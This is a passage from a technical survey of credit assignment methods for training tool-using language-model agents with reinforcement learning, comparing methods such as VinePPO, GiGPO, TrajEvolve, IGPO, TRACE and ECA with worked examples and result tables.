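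Even with equal overall length, the versions are not fully comparable, because dividing each rollout's advantage by its number of steps also changes the balance between rollouts. If a ten-step rollout and a five-step rollout have the same advantage, each step in the longer one gets half the weight, and clipping the whole batch does not correct this.

Zhou and colleagues addressed the problem more directly with ToolACE-2-8B. Over 20 seeds, they gave each rollout the same total credit and varied only which steps shared it. The table shows how much each variant's success rate differed from that of a version that shared the credit equally among all steps.

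| Steps that receive credit | Difference |
|---|---|
| One step | −4.8 points |
| About three steps visible to the checker | −1.7 points |
| About three random steps | −0.3 points |
| All tool calls, about five or six | +1.0 point |
| Every step, with the full advantage $A$ each | +3.3 points |

The last row, ordinary uniform credit, has a different total. Its lead of 3.3 points shows that the amount of credit, or the balance between rollouts, matters separately from coverage. In the same test, credit for the checker-visible steps was 5.0 points worse than ordinary uniform credit. When the totals are equal, the gap shrinks to 1.7 points, which could be due to chance (t = −1.76). The earlier BFCL-V3 comparisons therefore overstate the harm of concentrating credit on a few steps.

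The case against crediting a single step is much stronger, because doing so caused a clear loss of 4.8 points at equal total credit. τ²-bench's final-write credit also goes to a single step. When only the final state is checked, it is safer to leave the partial score on every step than to move it to the step where the database changed. This does not necessarily apply to rewards that add new information about the lookups, since they could give those steps credit of their own.

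A method meant to find the important steps needs to be compared with the random control used here, which gives the same amount of credit to the same number of randomly chosen steps. Otherwise, an improvement might come from crediting more steps or changing the size of the update.

Progress measurements can still be useful if they also credit earlier steps. Zhou and colleagues weighted each step by the progress still to come, so that a lookup gets some of the credit for a later write. Over five seeds on BFCL-V3 with the Qwen3 model, this scored 4.5 points higher than crediting only the steps visible to the checker. It scored 2.5 points higher than sharing credit equally among all steps, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +6.9.

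## Comparing tool calls by branching from the same point

Measuring progress shows where a rollout advanced, but not whether a different lookup would have changed the result. The most direct way to find out is to return to the point just before the lookup, try an alternative, complete the rollout many times from each choice, and compare the success rates.

### The difference from a restored state

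Suppose the bridge model has found 1883 and is about to send its second query. A trainer can save this point, then run one set of attempts that continue with "Golden Gate Bridge opening date" and another that continue with "Golden Gate Bridge length". Let $z_t$ be the saved state before step $t$, $a$ the call under test and $a'$ the alternative. The quantity to estimate is

$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}[R \mid z_t, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid z_t, a'].$$

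With rewards of 1 and 0, this is the difference between two success rates. If the trainer draws the alternatives from the policy itself, averaging the difference over them gives the true advantage of the call.

Zhang's survey proves that the average measured difference is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_t$ under three conditions:

- Each branch starts from the same state, including anything relevant that the text doesn't show, such as the contents of a database.
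- Both calls are possible in that state and have a consistent meaning.
- Both branches continue with the same policy, step limit and checker, and treat randomness in the same way.

The measured advantage applies only to the chosen alternative and the current policy. A good query has a large advantage over a search for the bridge's length, but almost none over a rewording of itself. Restoring the state also solves the problem in the earlier example of the two search engines and the hidden condition, because the trainer can run both engines under the same condition.

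The trainer has to run new continuations for both calls, because comparing new attempts with the one recorded result is misleading (Shah, 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*). If the recorded rollout failed because the model misread 1937 as 1933, rerunning it from the first search will often succeed, since the model may read the year correctly the second time. The harmless first search then looks like the cause. To diagnose failures, Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new attempt still clearly improves the outcome.

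Comparisons of single steps can also count the same success twice. If the bridge model needs both searches and can't retry, replacing either one lowers the reward from 1 to 0. Each search is then credited with 1, for a total of 2. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps and gives each search half. An exact calculation for ten steps would need success rates for 1,024 combinations. Shah tested a version that uses sampling instead, on an artificial three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame to those two steps and almost none to the third.

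### What a reliable comparison costs

If the true success rates are 40% and 30%, $n$ continuations from each branch give a difference with variance

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7}{n} = \frac{0.45}{n}.$$

The true difference of 0.10 equals two standard errors when $0.10 = 2\sqrt{0.45/n}$, which gives $n = 180$ continuations per branch. With that many, the measured difference still falls short of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 350 continuations per branch. If the success rates are 40% and 35%, the true difference equals two standard errors at about 750 continuations per branch.

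Testing one alternative at every step of a ten-step rollout, with 180 continuations for each of the two branches, takes 3,600 continuations. Later branches have fewer steps left to run, so this takes about as much computation as 2,000 complete rollouts, compared with the eight that a GRPO group might have.

Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce the number of continuations needed without changing what the comparison measures. If paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, about 90 continuations per branch are enough. Shah points out that this is hard to arrange for language models because the texts in the two branches soon differ.

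However, training doesn't need a reliable estimate for every step, because errors that average to zero partly cancel over many steps and questions. A trainer can therefore use far fewer continuations at each point. The full comparison is more useful for a small sample of steps, including as a check on credit signals that take less compute.

### A few continuations from every step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's critic with fresh continuations. Before each reasoning step, their method feeds the text so far back to the model, samples $K$ continuations and takes their success rate as the value of that point:

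$$\hat V(h_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

A step's advantage is the change in this value, as with a fully bootstrapped critic ($\lambda=0$), and all tokens in the step share that advantage. The extra continuations only measure values, and the policy gradient uses the original rollouts.

The default is nine continuations per value estimate. If the true success rate is 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 17 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 24 points. The advantage estimate is still unbiased, even with a single continuation. Accuracy rose as Kazemnejad and colleagues increased the number of continuations, $K$, from 1 to 3 and then to 9.

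The VinePPO experiments used models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, without tools. Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. But each update was more effective, so VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the small model and two thirds of the time for the large one.

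To see why, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated true values from 256 continuations per point. At picking the best of five possible next steps, the critic did little better than chance for most of training. Its predictions eventually came within 0.05 of the true value 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for VinePPO. An average of nine results can't fall within 0.05 of a true rate of 50%, so VinePPO's accuracy must come largely from points where success or failure was nearly certain. Most reasoning steps in their data barely changed the chance of success.

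The method takes more work with tools because every continuation calls them again. Running nine continuations from each point of a ten-step rollout adds as much work as about 50 complete rollouts.

### Comparing rollouts that reach the same state

Rollouts in a group sometimes reach the same state without deliberate branching, so their actions there can be compared without extra sampling. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced this idea as GiGPO in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. GiGPO groups all steps taken from the same environment state, such as the same page of search results in WebShop. Each step gets a discounted return $\gamma^d R$, where $d$ is the number of steps from there to the end and $\gamma$ is at most 1. The step's advantage is its return minus the mean for its state group, optionally divided by the group's standard deviation. GiGPO combines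 this with GRPO's advantage for the whole rollout.

Suppose one rollout opens the wrong product, goes back to the results, opens the right one and buys it. Another clicks "next page" from the same results and fails. If the purchase comes four steps after the wrong click and two after the right one, $\gamma = 0.9$ gives these values before any division:

| Action on the results page | Return | Step advantage |
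|---|---|---|
| Open the right product | 0.81 | +0.32 |
| Open the wrong product | 0.66 | +0.17 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.49 |

The order is sensible, but the wrong product still gets positive credit because the model recovered from the mistake. The two products' advantages differ only because of discounting, and they would be equal with $\gamma = 1$.

Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12 percentage points on ALFWorld and 9 on WebShop. Matching the states added less than 0.002% to the training time.

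The comparison becomes biased when the environment state is the same but the model's history differs. In the bridge example, a model that already knows 1883 may reach the same search page as one that doesn't, but tend to send a different next query. Its query then gets credit for knowledge the model already had. Zhang states that such logged comparisons require that, given the state, the choice of action is unrelated to how well either action would have turned out, and that both actions have a chance of occurring.

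He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured this bias by comparing GiGPO's advantages with those from groups whose histories also matched. The differences were substantial, though smaller than for GRPO. Using only fully matched groups would not work well, because they were rare and small. Their method, HGPO, therefore forms nested groups that share the current state, the last two states, the last three and so on. It computes an advantage in each and averages them with weights

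$$w_k = \frac{(k+1)^\alpha}{\sum_j (j+1)^\alpha},$$

where $k$ is the number of earlier states that match. With up to two earlier states and $\alpha=1$, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so closer matches count more. The variance formula in the paper treats the errors of these groups as uncorrelated, although the groups contain some of the same steps. The real reduction in noise may therefore be smaller.

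*TIGPO* (2026) describes GraphGPO, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2026, as merging identical states from all rollouts of a task into one graph and comparing the transitions that leave each state. *Back to the Definition* (2026) gives the score of a transition as $r\,w^d$, where $r$ is the reward for success, $d$ is the shortest distance in the graph to a successful end and $w$ is below 1. A failed rollout can thus receive credit for reaching a state from which another rollout succeeded.

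Scoring a state by its shortest path to success ignores how often attempts from that state succeed. With $w=0.9$, a state scores 0.81 if one attempt in twenty succeeds from it in two steps, but 0.66 if nineteen in twenty succeed in four steps. *Back to the Definition* instead calculates a step's advantage from the estimated values of the states before and after it, and proves that this approaches the true advantage as more attempts are added to the graph.

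*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives success rates, but the HGPO figures come from the HGPO paper, so they are less comparable.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
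| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| HGPO | 92.8% | 90.2% | 71.5% |

These methods suit ALFWorld and WebShop because those environments have a limited number of rooms and pages. In open web search, most states occur only once, so they provide no comparison. *STAPO* (2026) finds more matches by grouping free-text observations by similarity, but this may hide important differences. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) warns that even attempts that reach the same state can differ in how much progress they have made on the task.

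### Trees and branching where the model is uncertain

A trainer can also create shared states on purpose by continuing several rollouts from the same beginning. Generating eight ten-step rollouts separately takes 80 steps. If they share their first five steps, it takes 45, but there are then no alternatives to compare those five steps with.

Branching also changes what the group's mean reward measures. Suppose one rollout fails and another splits into three branches that all succeed. The plain mean of the four rewards is 0.75. Averaging the three branches first, then averaging that result with the failed rollout, gives 0.5, which is a better estimate of how often the model succeeds from the start. TEMPO, one of the tree methods in Zhang's survey, likewise passes rewards from the ends of branches back towards the beginning.

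ARPO, the method in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025), uses uncertainty to decide where to branch. Of its $M$ rollouts, it first samples $N$ complete ones and keeps the other $M-N$ for branches. After each tool reply, the model generates a few more tokens, and ARPO measures their entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. If entropy has risen since the start of the rollout, ARPO is more likely to branch there. This concentrates sampling on points where the model's next step is uncertain after a tool reply.

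One weakness is that several uncertain steps in a row can use up the budget. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a penalty for consecutive branches and adjusts how much of the budget goes to complete rollouts. The method outperformed seven other training methods across 14 benchmarks.

Entropy also doesn't reliably identify important decisions. A model may split probability between "opened in" and "was completed in" although both lead to the same search, or misread 1937 as 1933 with no uncertainty. *APPO* (2026) therefore combines entropy with a measure of how a token affects the likelihood of the text that follows. Entropy can still be a useful guide. Zhang reports that CARL, which trains only on high-entropy actions, matched its full-update baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates.

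*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) branches just before a tool call, and only if every attempt that used a tool failed. It keeps the reasoning up to that point and samples new calls. This is a better match than ARPO for a model that reasons well but writes poor queries, because ARPO branches after the query has returned its result.

### Deleting a step and replaying the rest

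A trainer can test whether a step was necessary by leaving it out. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a successful rollout, deletes one step and any later actions that depended on it, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, the deleted steps were redundant.

In one ALFWorld rollout, the model has to put a clean knife on a side table. It goes to two drawers and opens them without finding a knife, then walks to the countertop, takes a knife, cleans it at the sink and delivers it. Deleting the walk to either drawer also makes opening that drawer impossible, but the task still succeeds. Deleting any one of the other six actions makes the task fail. Because one replay tests both actions at a drawer, eight replays are enough to label all ten actions.

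TrajEvolve lowers the reward of successful rollouts according to their share of redundant steps and adds 0.5 to the advantage of each necessary step. It also trains a small model on these labels to find the first mistake in failed rollouts, where deletion can't provide a label. Every five updates, it edits some old rollouts by removing redundant steps, correcting invalid actions or retrying from a mistake. It runs the edited versions in the environment and trains on those that succeed.

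Wen and colleagues compared it with GRPO, GiGPO and RLOO. RLOO uses the mean reward of the other rollouts as its baseline and gives every step the same advantage. The table shows success rates.

| Starting model and task | GRPO | RLOO | GiGPO | TrajEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 78.1% | 74.2% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 87.5% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ALFWorld | 36.7% | 81.3% | 62.5% | 92.2% |
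| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 58.3% | 66.7% | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 65.9% | 76.0% | 68.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WebShop | 65.6% | 66.4% | 63.3% | 76.6% |

TrajEvolve led in every row. GiGPO's results are less consistent than its original paper suggests. With the seven-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GiGPO beat GRPO by less than a point, and RLOO, which uses no step-level credit, beat GiGPO in three of the six rows. The choice of baseline and normalization can therefore matter as much as comparing individual steps. Removing TrajEvolve's edited rollouts hurt performance more than removing its step-level credit, so its gain doesn't come mainly from that credit.

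An update took about 1.5 times as long as with GRPO. On ALFWorld, ordinary rollouts took 117 seconds and the replays added another 61, but the replays ran on CPUs and needed no language model.

A trainer can't use deletion to judge steps that only gather information. If the trainer deletes both bridge searches and replays the rest, the calculator still receives 1937 − 1883 and the answer is still 54, because the recorded subtraction already contains the years, so every search would look redundant. Wen and colleagues avoid this by marking all information-gathering steps as necessary, which prevents false penalties but doesn't show which searches were useful. To test a search, the trainer has to remove its result and let the model rewrite the later steps.

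### When the state cannot be restored

Zhang distinguishes between giving the model the same text again, restoring the model's internal state, and restoring the outside environment. The same text is usually enough to continue a mathematical argument. It is also a good approximation for a search model like Search-R1, which searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia and so gets the same passages for the same query.

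On a live website, a product may sell out between one branch and the next, or a login may expire. If the trainer runs all the attempts with one query before any with the other, these changes can look like an effect of the query. Alternating between the branches spreads gradual changes evenly over both, but it doesn't restore the original state.

The trainer also can't undo a real payment, so if the first branch pays for a hotel room, the second starts with a lower bank balance. A trainer can use a test copy of the service or a simulated tool, as Shah does, but the results apply to the real service only to the extent that the copy or simulation behaves like it. If a language model generates the service's replies, the comparison depends on that model's predictions of what the service would do.

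### Measuring the noise between identical replays

Even an exact copy of the text doesn't guarantee an exact replay. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. On a graphics processor, the order can depend on which other requests the model is handling. That difference in totals may change one sampled token, and everything generated after it can then be completely different.

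*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems. At tokens where the model's two best options were close, it compared continuations after each option. It ran this comparison three times with the same random seeds, twice from the model's saved internal state and once after processing the text again. The disagreement between the two saved-state runs is the noise floor. The table shows how often the estimated credit changed between positive, zero and negative, excluding tokens where every run gave zero.

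| Model and continuations per option | Two identical passes | Saved state and reprocessed text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% |
| A 7B model trained with GRPO, 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% |

Most changes were to or from zero, and direct sign reversals were much rarer. The differences averaged out to about zero, so methods like VinePPO that average over many steps are largely unaffected. Selecting individual "critical" tokens is less reliable. For Phi-4-mini, the tokens selected from the saved state and from reprocessed text overlapped by only 0.34, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.63 for two identical passes.

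Software that does arithmetic in the same order regardless of other requests removed every disagreement in Matteson's test, though it ran more slowly. It makes replays repeatable, but doesn't remove the sampling error from using only a few continuations.

A trainer can measure the noise floor of a tool-using pipeline by restoring one state twice and making the same call in both branches. The trainer runs the same number of continuations from each branch, records the difference in success rates, and repeats this for many states. If the true success rate is 40% and each branch has 180 continuations, independent sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of $\sqrt{0.48/180}$, or about 5 percentage points. If identical branches often differ by more than 10 points, something other than sampling is changing between them. Comparing the tools' replies to the first call in each branch can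 show whether the environment is responsible.

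## Rewarding intermediate calls with automatic checks and the known answer

Branching requires many extra continuations and a state that the trainer can restore. Scoring the calls in the rollouts the trainer already has takes much less computation. A program can check whether a call ran and whether its result contained something the model needed. If the trainer knows the correct answer, it can also measure how much each result raised the probability of that answer. Neither score needs human labels for the steps or a judging model.

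### Checking whether a call worked

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, allowing it one Wikipedia search before it answered. The search received a reward of 0.2 if it ran without an error and another 0.5 if its result contained an accepted answer. The final answer received 1 for an exact match, plus smaller amounts for containing the right answer and for correct formatting.

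Their method, MT-GRPO, computes separate group advantages for the steps and the final answer. (*When Credit Turns Against Tools* uses the same name for a different variant.) In a rollout with $K$ turns, the tokens of turn $k$ receive

$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{l-k} A^{\text{step}}_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^{\text{final}},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. With one search, the search tokens get $A^{\text{step}} + \alpha A^{\text{final}}$ and the answer tokens get $A^{\text{final}}$ alone.

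The table shows the effect on a group of four rollouts, with $\alpha=1$, a reward of 0.7 for a successful search, and a reward of 1 for a right answer. "Merged" means adding both rewards into one score per rollout and applying ordinary GRPO.

| Search | Answer | Final reward only | Merged | MT-GRPO, search tokens | MT-GRPO, answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the answer | Right | +1 | +1.39 | +2 | +1 |
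| Finds the answer | Wrong | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Error | Right | +1 | +0.25 | 0 | +1 |
| Error | Wrong | −1 | −1.39 | −2 | −1 |

Merging the rewards still gives the failed call in the third row more credit than the good search in the second row. MT-GRPO gives the two calls equal credit and assigns the remaining difference in credit to the answers.

MT-GRPO reached 50.1% exact-match accuracy, compared with 33.5% for training on the merged score and 4.7% before training. Training on final rewards alone gave 0%, because the model stopped making valid calls and rarely followed the required format. The merged score is therefore the more informative comparison, since both methods used the same checks.

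MT-GRPO is hard to extend to longer rollouts. A fair comparison at each turn needs several calls from the same state, so $G$ alternatives per turn over $K$ turns produce $G^{K-1}$ rollouts. With eight alternatives and five turns, that would be 4,096 rollouts. All rollouts in a group must also have the same number of turns.

PPO avoids both problems because its critic supplies the baseline, and the trainer can add each step reward at the end of its turn. Wei, Zeng and colleagues tested this on small Sokoban puzzles, where the game shows whether a move has put the box on its target. A three-billion-parameter model solved 65.6% of them with rewards at each turn, 50.8% with the same rewards added up and given at the end, and 38.3% with final rewards only. Their PPO experiments on search used a judging model to score the steps, so they don't test automatic checks. *Turn-PPO* (2025) also trains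 a critic on whole turns, and criticises MT-GRPO for often needing step weights tuned by hand.

Those weights matter because a model can satisfy a simple check without making progress. If every valid call earned 0.2, ten pointless calls would earn 2, twice the reward for an exact match. Checking whether the result contains the answer is stricter, but it would reject both good searches in the bridge example, as would the string match in Grounded Credit Assignment.

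### Rewarding new evidence

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, instead compare the retrieved passages with the documents needed to answer the question. For each needed document $i$, let $c_i$ be its best similarity to any passage from the current search, and $m_i$ the best similarity reached in earlier searches. With $n$ needed documents, the step reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(c_i - m_i,\, 0) \;-\; P,$$

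where $P$ is the share of the retrieved passages that the model has already seen. The similarity depends on how many distinctive words two texts share.

Suppose the first bridge search reaches a similarity of 0.9 with the Brooklyn document and 0.1 with the Golden Gate document, which earns it 0.5. The second search raises the Golden Gate similarity to 0.8, a gain of 0.35, but if one of its three passages is a repeat, the penalty leaves only 0.02. Repeating the first search exactly earns −1. The gains over a whole rollout total at most 1, so the penalty is severe and may discourage a useful search that returns some repeated passages.

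With a three-billion-parameter model, StepSearch beat Search-R1 by 5.7 to 15.2 points on four sets of questions that need several facts. But the two models had trained on different questions, so the step reward may not explain the whole gain. Wei, Zeng and colleagues later tested released versions with seven billion parameters on seven question sets. StepSearch averaged 37.3%, compared with 43.2% for the PPO version of Search-R1, and led on only one set.

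Besides the final answer, the method needs the supporting documents for every training question. It also rewards queries that resemble reference queries, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues prepared with the help of GPT-4o.

### How much a result raised the answer's probability

A trainer who knows only the final answer can still estimate how strongly an unfinished rollout points to it, by appending the answer to the rollout and computing the probability that a model gives each token of the answer. This takes one pass through the model and no further tool calls.

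Suppose the bridge model searches for when the Brooklyn Bridge opened, then for how long the Golden Gate Bridge is, then for when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. The probability of "54" starts at 0.01 and becomes 0.05, 0.04 and 0.60 after each search in turn. The last column uses the formula from TRACE, explained below.

| Search | Probability afterwards | Change | Change in logarithm | TRACE credit |
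|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn Bridge opening | 0.05 | +0.04 | +1.61 | +0.42 |
| Golden Gate Bridge length | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Golden Gate Bridge opening | 0.60 | +0.56 | +2.71 | +1.69 |
| Total | | +0.59 | +4.09 | +2.04 |

The first search made the answer five times as probable. That increase is 7% of the total change in probability but 39% of the total change in log probability. Measuring credit by log probability therefore gives more credit to early steps that make the answer more probable but still unlikely.

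In each column's total, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the start and end values. If the model repeats the third search and the probability stays at 0.60, the extra call gets no reward.

Changing the negative steps can break this property. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), which trains models to identify a concept by asking questions, sets all negative changes to zero so that temporary drops in confidence are not penalized. Doing this to the logarithms above would raise the total to 4.32. A model could then gain 0.22 every time the probability fell from 0.05 to 0.04 and recovered, and ten such cycles would give it more reward than the first useful search.

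### IGPO and the effect of averaging

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, built a training method, IGPO, on this measure. For a known answer with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_L$, the average log-probability after turn $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid h_{t+1}, y_{<j}),$$

where $h_{t+1}$ is the text up to and including that turn's result. The first version of the paper rewards the turn with $e^{\ell_t} - e^{\ell_{t-1}}$, and the version published at ICLR 2026 with $\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}$. The average keeps long answers from producing larger rewards merely because they have more tokens. The final turn earns a score for its word overlap with the known answer.

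IGPO normalizes the rewards within the group, then gives each turn the sum of its own normalized reward and all later ones. The table shows average word-overlap scores on seven question sets, with live web search and up to ten turns.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Changes in answer probability only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
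| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The combination was far better than either reward alone. At both sizes, training only on the changes beat GRPO on all four sets of questions that need several facts, but lost to it on all three sets of simpler ones. This suggests that the step reward improved searching over several turns. Computing this reward added less than 0.02% to the time each training step took.

Normalization weakens the protection against repeated calls, because after the group's average gain is subtracted from every step, a call with no effect no longer scores zero. If the average gain is positive, each such call lowers the rollout's total, and the same subtraction may discourage searches that help only a little. If the average is negative, because most results make the answer less probable, useless calls raise the total. *A²TGPO* (2026) compares each gain only with gains at the same turn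 on the same question, and rescales the sums so that early turns don't get larger advantages just because more turns follow them.

The reward for finding evidence is also small when the model can already answer the question from memory. If the answer starts with a probability of 0.95, even the best search can raise its log-probability by only 0.05. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the answer's probability given the retrieved documents with its probability given random ones. This separates the effect of the search from the effect of adding text, but the difference is still small for an answer the model remembers well, because that answer is probable in both cases.

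### TRACE and long searches

IGPO measures probabilities with the policy itself, which changes during training. Tao and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model in TRACE, so the same text always gets the same score. With $\ell_k$ as the average log-probability of the answer after $k$ tool calls, the remaining gap is $d_k = -\ell_k + 0.1$. The value of a partial rollout and the credit for the next call are

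$$V_k = \ln\frac{d_0}{d_k}, \qquad \delta_k = V_{k+1} - V_k = \ln\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

A call that halves the gap receives a credit of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however large the gap was. The constant 0.1 keeps the credit from becoming extreme when the answer is almost certain.

A search may list a useful page without showing its contents, so the probability rises only when the model opens the page. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In the bridge example, the three searches get +0.59, +0.71 and +1.69. The useless search for the bridge's length gets more than the search that found 1883 because it came just before the decisive search. Averaging breaks the exact telescoping that kept useless calls from earning credit.

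The calls near the end also receive part of the outcome advantage. The method then multiplies the total step credit by 0.2 and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard searches in a fixed document collection, and average accuracy across that test and three others that use live web search.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | TRACE |
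|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, average | 13.4% | 29.5% | 34.0% |
| 30 billion parameters, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4% | 36.4% | 42.6% |
| 30 billion parameters, average | 16.7% | 32.5% | 38.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training on final answers, and TRACE added 4.5 to 6.2 points. With the larger model, TRACE beat GSPO, another method without step credit, by only 2.9 points on BrowseComp-Plus. The ablations were single training runs, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. Training allowed up to 60 tool calls, but many searches were much shorter. One recorded evaluation averaged about 4.5 calls per rollout over 830 rollouts.

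Accuracy depended on the form and weight of the credit. For the smaller model, using plain changes in log-probability raised accuracy from 30.0% to 32.4%, and using the log-ratio raised it to 35.5%. Giving the step credit too much weight lowered accuracy to 31.1%, and looking too far ahead lowered it to 28.9%, below GRPO.

Two rollouts show that this measure can distinguish between calls that would all pass a simple check of whether they worked. In one, the model opened a match report that named the venue of a boxing match, and earned +5.86. A later text search that only confirmed the venue earned 0.00. In the other rollout, the model had to count how many of two sisters were mentioned in a sentence about a wedding. A text search found one sister's name, but in a sentence about the wrong wedding. The search worked as intended but earned −3.63, and the model then gave the wrong count.

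### Keeping the model's own words out of the score

The text before a final answer includes the model's reasoning as well as the tool results. If the model guesses correctly and writes "the answer may be 54" before finding any evidence, the measured probability of "54" can jump as if a search had found the answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, remove this influence. Their method, ECA, computes the average log-probability of the answer from a prompt that contains only the question and the distinct documents retrieved so far. The scorer is a copy of the current policy that stays fixed for each batch. Writing $\Phi(D)$ for the score of a document set $D$, the better of two versions credits search $k$ with

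$$\frac{\Phi(D_H) - \Phi(D_{k-1})}{2H},$$

where $H=3$ is the maximum number of searches. The first bridge search can therefore earn credit even if 1883 alone says little about "54", because the formula also counts what the later searches add.

A repeated search could also get credit for a good search after it. ECA prevents this by removing any positive credit from a search that returns no new documents. After normalization, the credit changes the advantage of the search and the reasoning before it by at most 0.2, while the final answer keeps its ordinary advantage.

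| Method | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Rollouts with a repeated query, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.8% | 29.9% | 23.9% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 37.8% | 42.4% |
| RLOO | 35.4% | 40.6% | 54.1% |
| ECA | 38.2% | 42.6% | 24.8% |

ECA's clearest effect on the smaller model was preventing the rise in repeated queries, while its accuracy was only one point higher than GRPO's. On the larger model, ECA scored 4.8 points above GRPO but 2.1 above RLOO, so part of its lead over GRPO is due to GRPO's weak result.

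ECA also produced a signal in 97.8% of the groups in which every rollout failed, but accuracy also depended on which tokens received the credit, as in *Coverage, Not Targeting*. When Wang, Wang and colleagues credited only the query and not the reasoning before it, 98.0% of the all-failed groups still had a signal, but accuracy fell to 35.3%, below GRPO's.

Restricting the score to documents doesn't ensure that they support the answer. A page that mentions 54 in another context may raise the probability of "54", and a page with a necessary intermediate fact may leave it unchanged. Failed rollouts can also earn credit for their searches, so the final reward must stay large enough to keep the model answering correctly.

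### Which step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of step reward that cannot change which policy is best. The trainer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number, and rewards each step with

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t).$$

This is potential-based reward shaping. With $\gamma=1$, the step rewards of a rollout add up to its final potential minus its starting potential. All rollouts on a question share the same starting potential, so if the trainer also sets the potential to zero once the model has answered, every rollout's total reward changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

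The potential has to be zero after the final answer, and telescoping alone does not ensure this. Suppose one search strategy is right 70% of the time and reaches an average potential of 1 just before answering, while another is right 65% of the time and reaches 2. If both start at 0 and the step rewards have a weight of 0.2, the average total rewards are 0.90 and 1.05, so the less accurate strategy gets the higher reward. Setting the potential to zero after the answer subtracts 0.2 from the first total and 0.4 from the second, which brings them back to 0.70 and 0.65.

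IGPO, TRACE and ECA do not subtract the final potential in this way, so they can change which policy is best. Giving fixed rewards for valid calls, penalizing repeated passages and removing negative changes can also change the best policy. *TIPS* (Xie et al., 2026) uses the answer's likelihood under a teacher model as a potential and describes the resulting guidance as policy-invariant. With a seven-billion-parameter model, this guidance improved average exact match by 11.8% relative to PPO.

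With exact shaping, the shaping rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(h_t)$, so the step's total credit is $R - \Phi(h_t)$. The potential therefore acts like a critic used only as a baseline, which can reduce noise but leaves the average gradient unchanged. A poor potential, such as one that misleading text can raise, may slow training but doesn't change its goal.

The same guarantee means that exact shaping can't correct a flaw in the final reward. If a right answer from memory and a right answer from evidence both earn a reward of 1, they remain equally good after shaping. A trainer who wants the model to prefer evidence has to change the objective, for example by adding a step reward that favours rollouts with better documents.

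### Tasks without a single known answer

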